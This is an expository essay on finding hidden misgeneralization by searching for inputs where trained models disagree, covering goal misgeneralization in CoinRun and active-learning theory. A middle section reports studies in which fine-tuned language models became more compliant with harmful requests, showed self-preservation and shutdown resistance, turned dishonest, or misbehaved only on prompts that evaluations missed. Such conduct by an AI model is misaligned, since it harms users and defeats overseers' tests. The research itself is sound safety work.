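# Using disagreement between models to find hidden misgeneralization before deployment

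## How a model can pass its tests and still have learned the wrong rule

A developer trains a model on inputs with known answers until its outputs match them, then tests it on further examples held back from training. This test covers only inputs like the ones the developer collected. A model can therefore answer every test example correctly using a rule that nobody intended. Misgeneralization occurs when such a rule gives the right behaviour on the training distribution (the kinds of input the training examples come from, in their usual proportions) but the wrong behaviour elsewhere. One way to look for it before release is to train several models on the same data, search for inputs on which their outputs differ, and ask people which output is right.

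The usual illustration is a parable about tanks. In the version told in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the US Army builds a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well on little data, and the researchers find that it has learned to measure brightness, because all their pictures of Soviet tanks were taken in sunshine and all their pictures of American tanks under cloud.

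This almost certainly never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects tellings from several decades. The tank photos are sunny in some and cloudy in others, and in some, the cause is the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin at a conference in the 1960s. In an email that *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences* reproduces, Fredkin recalls pointing out after a talk on tank detection that the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without them was cloudy. According to the essay on the legend, the researchers he was addressing had built their data in a way that avoided the problem.

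The parable is still useful because it is small enough to work through completely. One candidate rule classifies pictures by tank type, and another calls every bright picture Soviet and every dim one American.

| Picture | In the training set? | "Tank type" gives | "Brightness" gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| US tank, cloudy | Yes | US | US |
| US tank, sunny | No | US | Soviet |

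More pictures of the first two kinds will never separate the rules, however many the army takes. Nor will a held-out test from the same two days. In Yudkowsky's own telling from 2008, the researchers had set aside half of their 200 photographs, and the network classified every one of those correctly too. A single label on a picture of the third kind settles the matter: once a person marks it "US", the brightness rule is dead. (A Soviet tank under cloud would do equally well.)

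Learning theory has exact terms for all this. A learner's hypothesis class, *H*, is the set of input-to-output rules it can choose from. The version space, *V*, consists of the hypotheses in *H* that fit all the labelled data seen so far; after training on the tank pictures it still contains both rules. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses in a given set give different outputs:

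DIS(*V*) = { *x* : *h*(*x*) ≠ *h*′(*x*) for some *h* and *h*′ in *V* }

A problem is realizable if the true rule belongs to *H*. Correct labels then never eliminate the true rule, so wherever all the rules in the version space give the same answer, that answer is correct, and only a label from inside the disagreement region can narrow the version space further. This reasoning fails if the problem is not realizable. If a learner could represent only brightness thresholds, all the rules in its version space would give sunny American tanks the same wrong label.

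The VC dimension, the standard measure of how rich a hypothesis class is, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "Soviet if brighter than some threshold" have VC dimension 1. They can give any single picture either label, but they cannot label the dimmer of two pictures Soviet and the brighter one American.

Neural networks can represent an enormous range of functions. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, says of training data that "infinitely many functions can match that data while diverging elsewhere". Which one a training run produces depends partly on the learner's inductive biases, its built-in preferences among rules that fit equally well, and partly on luck, such as the random numbers that initialize the network. Nobody can list all the functions that fit the data (the version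 space), so practitioners compare the outputs of a committee, a finite set of models that stands in for it. The differences between these models begin to matter under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training or tests.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe a real case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. By the end of training, such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time, according to Plaut in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. When Langosco and colleagues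 put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers also tested which wrong rule the agent had learned. "Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well, so they changed the end wall to let the agent pass through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, as "go right" predicts. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how promising each position is, rated positions beside the wall highest, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. One training run on one set of levels had thus produced two components with different unintended rules. A committee of these two would have disagreed about the wall but not about the coin, which both ignored.

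The failure was partial, since the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. But this fix requires developers to know that they should vary the coin's position. Plaut's collaborators later tried to make the agent detect the ambiguity itself and ask for help, with moderate success at best.

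Sometimes even the designers' intention is unclear. In another of the experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training didn't specify which.

### How language models' tendencies spread

The unintended rules are harder to name in language models, and researchers have often failed to predict them. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that the field has "repeatedly been surprised". The best-known example they give is emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned (trained further) on code with security holes start to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

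Hunter and colleagues mapped such effects by pushing three models towards each of 24 traits, including sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking. They used up to four methods per model: a system prompt, a few worked examples, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. After each push, they measured all the other traits, which moved about a quarter as far as the target trait, sometimes in harmful directions. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience made it more inclined towards self-preservation. They then investigated what could have predicted the side effects of fine-tuning.

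| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of fine-tuning on other traits, same model | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning from descriptions | about 0.35 at best |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

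Running the experiment on something similar gives the best forecasts, and reasoning about it gives much worse ones. The top row also shows a risk in building a committee, since models whose tendencies shift in the same way will not expose one another's misgeneralization. The numbers are rough because each combination ran only once and one model did nearly all the scoring. Some of the traits also overlap in meaning, so part of the "spread" is expected.

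Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well researchers can predict what a model will learn from a dataset. They used automated search to produce small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned on one set of everyday questions, none of them about distress, responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each would induce. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 predictions. Chance was 50%, because most datasets induce several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, though part of its lead came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets induced.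 Because the search selected for surprising datasets, the 63% is weak evidence of how well researchers could predict the effects of ordinary training data. But ordinary data can also have surprising effects. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills examples that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after deployment.

Tests can miss a problem even when developers are looking for it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to correct the resulting misalignment with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The model then passed the standard evaluations for emergent misalignment. It still misbehaved occasionally, but only when prompts resembled the original code data, and the standard evaluation questions don't resemble that data.

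There is evidence on the other side. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the behaviour appeared in others, such as do-it-yourself advice. Across models and training settings the two rates fell close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

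Here *p*_in and *p*_out are the rates inside and outside the training domain, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches rates near 0 and 1, and α and β are constants for each pair of domains. A line fitted without one model and then used to predict that model's rates explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophantic ones. So some misgeneralization is quite regular. But calibrating the line requires measurements in the second domain, so it doesn't help find kinds of input that nobody has thought to test.

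### The proposal and its conditions

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues called that search problem inductive ambiguity identification, a name they took from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. They wanted systems that detect when the training data leaves the right answer badly underdetermined, and that ask a person in those cases and no others. They linked this to active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. One kind of active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks about inputs whose labels will eliminate some of them. For the tank classifier, it would ask about a picture of an American tank in sunshine, which it could generate or, more realistically, pick from a large unlabelled collection.

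They also explained why existing theory did not solve the problem. Work on active learning usually assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or test examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution that was available to the learner during training. They called both assumptions "far too strong" for general use. Rich models don't meet the first assumption, and the second fails when real-world inputs change, sometimes in response to the model itself. In their example, the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. Formal guarantees exist for learners that answer only when all their plausible hypotheses agree, but the efficient algorithms known at the time covered only simple hypothesis classes.

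Not every disagreement is worth asking the user about. The useful ones are between different interpretations of the labels, such as whether they mark bright pictures or pictures of tanks. A learner that has settled on brightness could use all its queries on half-lit pictures to find the exact threshold, and never test whether the user meant tanks.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) restated the proposal for deep learning. Misgeneralization can arise whenever two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. As one remedy, they suggested representing all the functions that fit the training data, for instance with an ensemble of networks, and deferring to humans wherever these functions disagree. They saw problems besides the extra computation. A system that acts only on unanimous agreement may defer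 so often that it is useless, while the behavior of one that averages over the functions depends heavily on how it weights them beforehand.

Deferring in this way is abstention, in which a deployed system declines to answer and passes the input to someone else. Developers can also run the same comparison before release to find the disputed inputs and settle them in advance. Either way, a person has to supply something the data lacks. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter now finds a vase in the way. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, and analyzing the same data more cleverly can't show which is right.

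The method catches a given failure only if three conditions hold. First, the models in the committee must disagree on the failing input. With two possible outputs, this means one model must be right where another is wrong; with many, as in free text, two models can also disagree by being wrong in different ways. If every model measures brightness, they will all label the sunny American tank Soviet, and this shared error will produce no disagreement. Second, the search must reach the failing input, which it cannot do if the only unlabelled photographs come from the same two days as the training set. Third, the judge must decide correctly. Someone who cannot tell the tanks apart may throw out the right rule and keep the wrong one, leaving the developer worse off than before the search. Losses at the three stages multiply, so if each condition held for 80% of the failures that met the previous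 ones, the method would catch about half of all failures.

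## How many labels it takes when only disagreements are labelled

People have to label the inputs on which models disagree, and their time is usually the main expense. Label complexity is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. A passive learner receives labels for randomly chosen inputs, while an active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled from a large unlabelled supply. In most of the theory, accuracy means average error, so the learner must return a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

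The brightness rules from the tank parable show how many labels an active learner can save. Suppose the right label really does depend on brightness, brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only the threshold is unknown. Each label reveals whether the threshold lies above or below one picture's brightness. With randomly chosen pictures, the gap that must contain the threshold shrinks in proportion to one over the number of labels, so an error of 0.001 takes about a thousand labels. An active learner can halve the gap each time by requesting the label of the picture in the middle, so ten labels shrink it to 1/1,024.

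### Query by committee

Most hypothesis classes have no obvious midpoint. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a substitute called query by committee, which Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed for a committee of two. It starts from a prior, a weighting of the hypotheses by how plausible they are before any labels arrive, and repeats four steps:

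1. Take a random unlabelled input.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space, in proportion to their prior weights.
3. If both give the input the same label, discard it and start again.
4. If they differ, request the correct label and remove every hypothesis that gets it wrong.

The algorithm stops after discarding many inputs in a row. From then on, it labels each new input using a hypothesis drawn at random from those that remain.

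This procedure favours inputs that split the version space evenly. If a fraction *F* of the version space (by prior weight) gives an input one label and the rest give it the other, two random draws differ with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*). That is one half for an even split but only about 2% when 1% of the hypotheses dissent. The expected information from the label follows the same pattern:

*G*(*F*) = −*F* log₂ *F* − (1 − *F*) log₂(1 − *F*)

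It is one bit for an even split and zero when the hypotheses are unanimous.

The main theorem of Freund and colleagues concerns classes of finite VC dimension *d* for which every request yields, on average, more than some fixed amount *g* > 0 of information, whatever the earlier answers were. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then reaches an error below ε using fewer than

*n* = (10(*d* + 1)/*g*) ln(4*m*/δ)

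labels. Here *m* is a limit on the number of unlabelled inputs it examines, which grows roughly as *d*/(*g*ε). Since ε enters the label count only through a logarithm, the error falls exponentially as labels accumulate.

The proof compares the information in all the labels with the information in the requested ones. A class of VC dimension *d* can label *m* inputs in only a limited number of ways, so all *m* labels carry at most about (*d* + 1) log₂(*m*/*d*) bits. The *n* requested labels carry at least about *gn* bits, which can't exceed the total for the full set. So *m* has to grow exponentially with *n*, and the runs of discarded inputs between requests get longer. Long runs mean that two random hypotheses rarely differ.

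The last step infers low error from rare disagreement, which requires a strong assumption that the true rule is a random draw from the prior. The true rule is then statistically another member of the version space, so two members differ exactly as often as one member is wrong. Without that assumption the step fails, because two committee members that both measure brightness may hardly ever differ and still be wrong about tanks.

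For the threshold problem, Freund, Seung and colleagues calculated an information gain of 0.84 bits per label requested in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the theorem then gives an upper limit of about 550 labels and 125 million unlabelled inputs, which is far more than the problem needs. Reducing ε tenfold adds only about 60 labels, so the theorem helps show how slowly the number of labels grows, even though it is nearly useless for deciding how many to plan for.

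High information gain from each label is not enough by itself. Suppose the pictures come equally from two cameras, each with its own threshold. A learner that constructs its own test pictures could keep bisecting the range that contains the first camera's threshold, gaining a full bit each time, and learn nothing about the second. Query by committee avoids this because it selects inputs from the natural stream, where half the pictures are from the second camera. Constructed inputs can also be impossible to label. Freund and colleagues mention that when Baum and Lang tried them on handwritten characters, many of the generated images contained no recognizable character. But a learner that only filters the stream can't request labels for inputs that the stream doesn't contain.

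### Requesting every label in dispute

An algorithm that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994 needs no prior. It goes through the unlabelled inputs in order and requests a label whenever any two hypotheses in the version space disagree, however implausible either may be. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, notes that people call such methods "mellow" because they skip only the labels they can already infer. In a realizable problem, those inferences are always correct.

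The algorithm can check whether an input is in dispute without listing the version space. It tries to fit a hypothesis to all the labels so far plus a positive label for the new input, then does the same with a negative label. If both fits succeed, the input is in dispute.

In the threshold problem, the algorithm requests labels at random points in the gap rather than at its midpoint. If every position of the threshold is equally likely beforehand, the cost of locating it to within 0.001, or about ten bits, works out as follows:

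| How the learner chooses inputs | Average information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the gap | 1 bit | 10 |
| Query by committee | 0.84 bits | about 12 |
| Any input in dispute | 0.72 bits | about 14 |
| At random | falls towards zero | of the order of 1,000 |

In this problem, nearly all the reduction in labels comes from not labelling the inputs on which the models agree, and choosing cleverly among the disputed inputs makes little further difference.

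How far this holds elsewhere depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks. Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient. Let the distance between two hypotheses be the fraction of inputs on which they differ, and let *B*(*h*\*, *r*) contain every hypothesis in the class within distance *r* of the best one, *h*\*. Writing *P* for the probability of drawing an input from a given region, the coefficient is

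θ(ε) = sup over *r* > ε of *P*(DIS(*B*(*h*\*, *r*))) / *r*

or 1 if that is larger. Each hypothesis in the ball departs from *h*\* on at most a fraction *r* of inputs, but different hypotheses may depart in different places. The coefficient compares the size of all these departures together with the largest that any one hypothesis is allowed. If θ is 2, hypotheses that are each within 1% of the best one dispute at most 2% of inputs between them.

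A rough calculation shows how θ enters the label complexity of a realizable problem. Suppose every remaining hypothesis is within distance *r* of the truth. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner needs the labels of about *d*/*r* random inputs to bring them all within *r*/2. But it can infer the labels outside the disagreement region, and at most a fraction θ*r* of inputs fall inside that region, so the learner needs to request only about (*d*/*r*) × θ*r* = *d*θ labels. This number doesn't depend on *r*, so each halving of the error takes about the same number of labels. Reaching error ε therefore takes about *d*θ log(1/ε) labels, against *d*/ε for a passive learner.

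For a threshold at *t*, the rules within distance *r* are those with thresholds between *t* − *r* and *t* + *r*. They disagree only on inputs in that range, which make up 2*r* of all inputs, so θ = 2.

In a richer example, inputs are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in *d* dimensions, and each hypothesis cuts the sphere in half with a plane through its centre. This class of hypotheses has VC dimension *d*.

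- Two planes at an angle α give different labels on a fraction α/π of the sphere. A hypothesis within distance *r* of the truth therefore tilts the true plane by at most π*r*.
- The inputs in dispute lie in a band that extends about π*r* to either side of the true plane, when *r* is small.
- In high dimensions most of a sphere's surface is close to any such plane. The signed distance from the plane varies by about 1/√*d*, and its probability density near zero is about √(*d*/2π).
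- The band thus contains a share of about 2π*r* × √(*d*/2π) = *r*√(2π*d*) of the inputs, which makes θ about 2.5√*d*.

With 100 dimensions, θ is about 25. For ε = 0.001 and ignoring constants, the active learner needs about 17,000 labels and a passive one needs 100,000, which is a much smaller saving than for thresholds. Choosing among the disputed inputs can help more here, because most disputed inputs split the version space very unevenly in high dimensions. For a closely related class of problems, Freund and colleagues proved that query by committee gains at least 0.67 bits per label in any number of dimensions.

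### What noise costs

These figures assume that some rule in the class is perfect and that every label is right. Real judges make mistakes, and the best available rule may be wrong on some inputs. Let ν be the error rate of the best hypothesis, measured against the labels that judges give, and let ε now be the error the learner may add to it. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, give the standard upper bounds, which leave out constants and some logarithmic factors:

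| | Passive learner | Active learner |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable (ν = 0) | *d*/ε | *d*θ ln(1/ε) |
| Noisy | *d*(ν + ε)/ε² | *d*θ(ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) |

For the threshold problem with ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the formulas give about 11,000 labels for the passive learner and 210 for the active one. If ν rises to 0.1, they give about 101,000 and 20,000. Once noise dominates, the saving is a factor of roughly 1/(θν), so it no longer grows as the target becomes stricter. With half-spaces in 100 dimensions, noise of about 4% is enough to eliminate the saving.

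Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, express the same label requirement in terms of the number of inputs examined. Their bound on the number of label requests after *n* inputs includes a term of about 2θν*n*, so on a noisy problem the algorithm keeps requesting labels at a steady rate. Earlier lower bounds show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a term proportional to ν*n*.

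Noise also means that one mistaken label can permanently remove the best hypothesis from the version space. The usual remedy is to keep every hypothesis whose measured error is not clearly worse than the lowest. Beygelzimer and colleagues use no version space. For each input, their algorithm compares the hypothesis that best fits the labels with the best-fitting one that gives this input the opposite label. If the two fit almost equally well, it requests the label. Otherwise it requests the label with a smaller probability *p* that is never zero, and weights any label it receives by 1/*p*. This makes the error estimates unbiased, even for models outside the original class. Data gathered only from a disagreement region don't give unbiased estimates, so they are less useful for evaluating a later model.

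*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Langford and Schapire, 2015) proves a bound on the number of labels needed in which the best hypothesis's errors raise that number only where good hypotheses disagree. The paper also tests several active learning algorithms on many datasets. They usually beat passive learning, but the margin depended on careful tuning of their settings.

### A failure that could be anywhere

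After a small change to the threshold problem, labelling only disagreements no longer reduces the number of labels needed. The inputs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but each label now records whether a model fails on that input. The developer knows that any failures occupy a single interval, but not where it is or how wide. Suppose there are in fact no failures.

Every label is "correct", so after 500 labels the version space still contains every failure interval narrow enough to fit between two neighbouring tested inputs. Any untested input lies inside some of these intervals and outside others. The hypotheses therefore disagree on every untested input, and the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm requests every label, just as a passive learner would.

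The hypotheses within distance *r* of "no failures" are all the intervals of width *r* or less. Together they cover the whole line, so the probability in the formula is 1 and the ratio is 1/*r*. With a target of 0.001, the coefficient θ is 1,000, its largest possible value.

If there is a failure interval of width *w*, Hanneke's calculation gives a coefficient of 1/*w* or 4, whichever is larger, once ε is small enough. Until a label lands inside the interval, the learner has nothing to guide it. Once one does, the disagreement region collapses to two gaps, one around each edge, and the learner can narrow these as quickly as it would a threshold. Almost all the cost is in the first hit:

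| Share of inputs that fail | Average labels before the first failure | Chance that 1,000 labels find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

In the last row, a learner that reports "no failures" has an error of 0.0001, a tenth of the 0.001 target, even though it has found none of the failures the developer was looking for.

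Rare hidden failures in neural networks are much like exceptions in the interval class. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-4o misbehaved only on prompts resembling its insecure-code data. If a network is flexible enough to behave differently on almost any small set of inputs, good behaviour on one input is no evidence against an exception far away. A committee of a few trained networks will disagree on far fewer inputs than the full version space does. But the committee agrees wherever training happened to give its members the same answer, and the evidence may not have ruled out other answers there.

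In the interval example, learning a good rule can also take fewer labels than verifying it. When there are no failures, an algorithm that returns "no failures" by default is exactly right without using any labels. But if the inputs vary continuously, no finite number of labels can confirm that it is exactly right. Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan showed in 2010 that when there are no failures, finding a rule with low error and verifying that its error is low together take essentially as many labels as passive learning.

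Hanneke used this gap to prove that for every class of finite VC dimension, there is an active learner whose label requirement grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε approaches zero. In the interval problem, his method picks an untested input *x*₁ and considers the hypotheses that place a failure there. After many "correct" labels, these can only be narrow intervals around *x*₁, so they all label distant inputs "correct". The algorithm then gives those inputs that label without requesting it. This is valid after enough labels, but how many are enough depends on the true rule, which the developer doesn't know. If one input in 10,000 fails and the algorithm has received only 1,000 labels, it will probably mark the failures "correct" too. So the theorem offers little to a developer who needs evidence that a failure is absent.

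### The star number

In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) found a general measure of this difficulty, the star number, that doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs. The star number of a class is the largest *s* for which there are inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₛ and hypotheses *h*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₛ in the class such that each *hᵢ* differs from *h*₀ on *xᵢ* and on none of the other listed inputs. If there is no largest *s*, the star number is infinite.

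We can read *h*₀ as "the model never fails" and *hᵢ* as "among these inputs, the model fails only on *xᵢ*". Learning that the model behaves correctly on *x*₁ eliminates only *h*₁, so ruling out every isolated failure requires labelling all *s* inputs.

| Hypothesis class | Star number |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 2 |
| Intervals at least *w* wide, on a line of length 1 | about 2/*w* |
| Intervals of any width | infinite |
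| Half-planes, and half-spaces in higher dimensions | infinite |

In the realizable case, Hanneke and Yang show that under the worst distribution of inputs, a learner needs at least on the order of *s* or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller. They also give an algorithm that never needs more than about *s* ln(1/ε). For intervals at least 0.01 wide, *s* is about 200, so active learning still helps when the target error ε is 0.001. For intervals that may be as narrow as 0.001, *s* is about 2,000, and the lower bound is again on the order of a thousand labels. A developer who can justify a minimum size for failures therefore has a guaranteed limit on how many labels the algorithm needs.

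The entry for half-planes is consistent with the modest coefficient calculated for the sphere because the two concern different inputs. When any number of points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so each point can be an isolated exception. Such exceptions are a minor part of the problem when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, but an unfavourable distribution can consist entirely of them. Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest disagreement coefficient over all distributions equals the star number. A small coefficient measured on one set of inputs therefore does not guarantee a small one on another.

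They also show that, in a common noise model that limits how many inputs have nearly random labels, active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning once the accuracy target is strict enough, whatever the star number. Part of the reduction comes from requesting labels for the same input repeatedly, while limiting requests for inputs whose labels are nearly random.

### Asking for a counterexample

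Finding the first failure by labelling inputs one at a time is slow, but sometimes a person can supply one directly. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) formalizes a request for such a failure as a query to a second kind of oracle (an idealized source of answers), called SEARCH. Given a version space, SEARCH returns a labelled input that every hypothesis in that space gets wrong, or nothing if no such input exists.

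With two possible labels, every hypothesis in the version space gives such an input the same wrong label, so comparing the hypotheses cannot reveal the error. The counterexample also proves that the class is too simple to contain the true rule, so the learner should move to a richer class.

In the interval problem, the learner could begin with a class containing only the rule "no failures". One failing input refutes that rule, and the learner then switches to the class of intervals. Because it already has a point inside the right interval, it only has to find the two edges. For a failure affecting one input in 1,000, this single counterexample replaces about a thousand ordinary labels. A learner that began with all intervals would get no counterexample from SEARCH, because its version space would already contain the true rule.

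Someone still has to find the counterexample. Users who report errors and testers who try to provoke them can do this, often because they know where to look. Unlike an empty result from the oracle, an empty result from a tester doesn't prove that no shared error exists, because the tester may have looked in the wrong place.

### Guarantees for several groups at once

Another way to deal with rare failures is to require low error on each of several groups of inputs, so that good results on common inputs cannot hide bad ones on a small group. For example, a medical classifier might have to perform well on each subtype of cancer. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that labelling only disagreements is then no longer enough.

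In their example, two classifiers disagree on half the inputs in each of two groups. On the inputs where the classifiers agree, both are always right in group 1 and wrong half the time in group 2.

| Error rate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, disputed inputs | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| Second classifier, disputed inputs | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| First classifier, all inputs | 12.5% | 42% | 42% |
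| Second classifier, all inputs | 17% | 25% | 25% |

The first classifier seems slightly better on the disputed inputs alone, but its worst-group error over all inputs is much higher. This reversal can't happen with only one distribution, because the two classifiers make the same mistakes wherever they agree, and those mistakes cancel when the classifiers are compared. Finding the worst group requires each group's actual error rate, including the errors that the classifiers share.

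Rittler and Chaudhuri's algorithm also labels random inputs from the region of agreement. All the remaining classifiers give the same answers there, so it needs to check only one of them. Measuring a single error rate to within ε still takes on the order of 1/ε² labels per group, or about 10,000 when ε is one percentage point.

Zhang and Zhou reduced the cost. For *k* groups, with θ now standing for the largest coefficient in any of them, their algorithm needs about

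θ(*d* + *k*)(ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) + *k*ν/ε²

labels, where ν is the lowest worst-group error that any hypothesis in the class achieves. When ε is at least 100 times ν, θ(*d* + *k*) ln(1/ε) labels are enough. Earlier bounds multiplied *d* by *k* rather than adding them, which for *d* = 100 and 20 groups means a factor of 2,000 instead of 120. Zhang and Zhou also proved that the final term is unavoidable for any learner that must return a hypothesis from the class. With ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, that term alone is about 10,000 labels per group.

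The learner's error in its worst group exceeds the lowest achievable level by at most ε. The same limit holds for any mixture of the groups, even if their proportions change after release. A failure that affects one input in 10,000 overall may affect half the inputs in a well-chosen group, where a few labels would reveal it. But the developer has to specify that group beforehand and be able to sample from it.

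The theory guarantees only a low average error on inputs from the same distribution as the sample. A rule with an error rate of 0.001 may fail on every input of a kind that makes up one in 2,000 of the sample. If that kind later grows to 5% of use, the error rate will be at least 5%, which is consistent with the theorem. Even if the mix of inputs stays the same, a service with ten million requests a day could give 10,000 wrong answers daily within the bound, possibly all on the same subject. A learner that abstains wherever its remaining hypotheses disagree can sometimes do better on unfamiliar inputs, but only under conditions that these label counts do not ensure.

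## When unanimous agreement can be relied on under a changed distribution

Unanimous agreement can show that the output for a single input is correct, whatever the input's source. If the true rule belongs to the version space, and every member gives the input the same output, then the true rule gives that output too.

This argument does not depend on probability, so it holds equally for a familiar input, an input from a new country and one that an adversary designed. But it requires the true rule to be among those compared and the whole version space to agree, and a committee is only a small sample of that space. In practice, the members of a rich version space may also agree on very little.

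### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied perfect selective classification, in which a classifier may abstain but must never be wrong when it answers. Their learner answers when all hypotheses in the version space (those consistent with the training data) agree, and abstains otherwise. No other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more often, because any answer on a disputed input contradicts at least one consistent hypothesis, which could be the true rule.

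The usual practice of abstaining when a model's confidence score is low does not give this guarantee, because a network that has learned to measure brightness may give a high confidence score to its prediction for a sunny American tank.

The drawback is that the strategy sometimes abstains. For a finite class *H* and *m* training examples, it abstains on at most a fraction of about (|*H*| + ln(1/δ))/*m* of inputs from the training distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring constants, a class of 1,000 rules needs about 100,000 examples to bring abstention down to 1%. The bound grows linearly with the number of rules, whereas bounds on ordinary learning grow only with its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the abstention bound is nearly the best possible.

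For infinite hypothesis classes, there is no general limit on abstention. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which a linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by abstaining everywhere. On more favourable distributions, such as mixtures of a few Gaussians in low dimension, abstention falls towards zero as the sample grows. The rate depends on the disagreement coefficient. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) confirms this for noisy problems too.

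In 1988 Rivest and Sloan proposed "reliable and probably useful" learning, in which a learner must never err and must rarely abstain. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, showed that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles in this sense. Tiny rectangles cause the same trouble as narrow failure intervals. If the true rectangle is so small that every training point falls outside it, the learner must abstain on every new point, even though "outside" would nearly always be right.

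These abstention rates apply only to inputs from the training distribution. Under distribution shift the answers remain correct, but there may be none.

### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped the assumption of a fixed distribution. An opponent picks the true rule from a known class and then presents inputs one at a time, in any order. For each input the learner either predicts or says "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only after saying "I don't know". A run fails if the learner makes a single wrong prediction. The learner must keep the chance of failure below δ and stay within a preset limit on how often it says "I don't know".

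For a finite class without noise, a learner can succeed by tracking the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with every label so far, and predicting only when they all agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and receives a label that eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it says this at most |*H*| − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out, where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. Memorizing the outcome for each guest list could take over a million evenings.

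The same idea works for a committee of learners that use different kinds of model. Suppose one learner can fit only distances from an unknown point on a line, and another can fit only linear functions. If input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4, each learner has exactly one rule left. For input 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the linear learner predicts 5/3. Because each has only one rule left, only comparing their predictions shows that the data don't determine the output for input 1.

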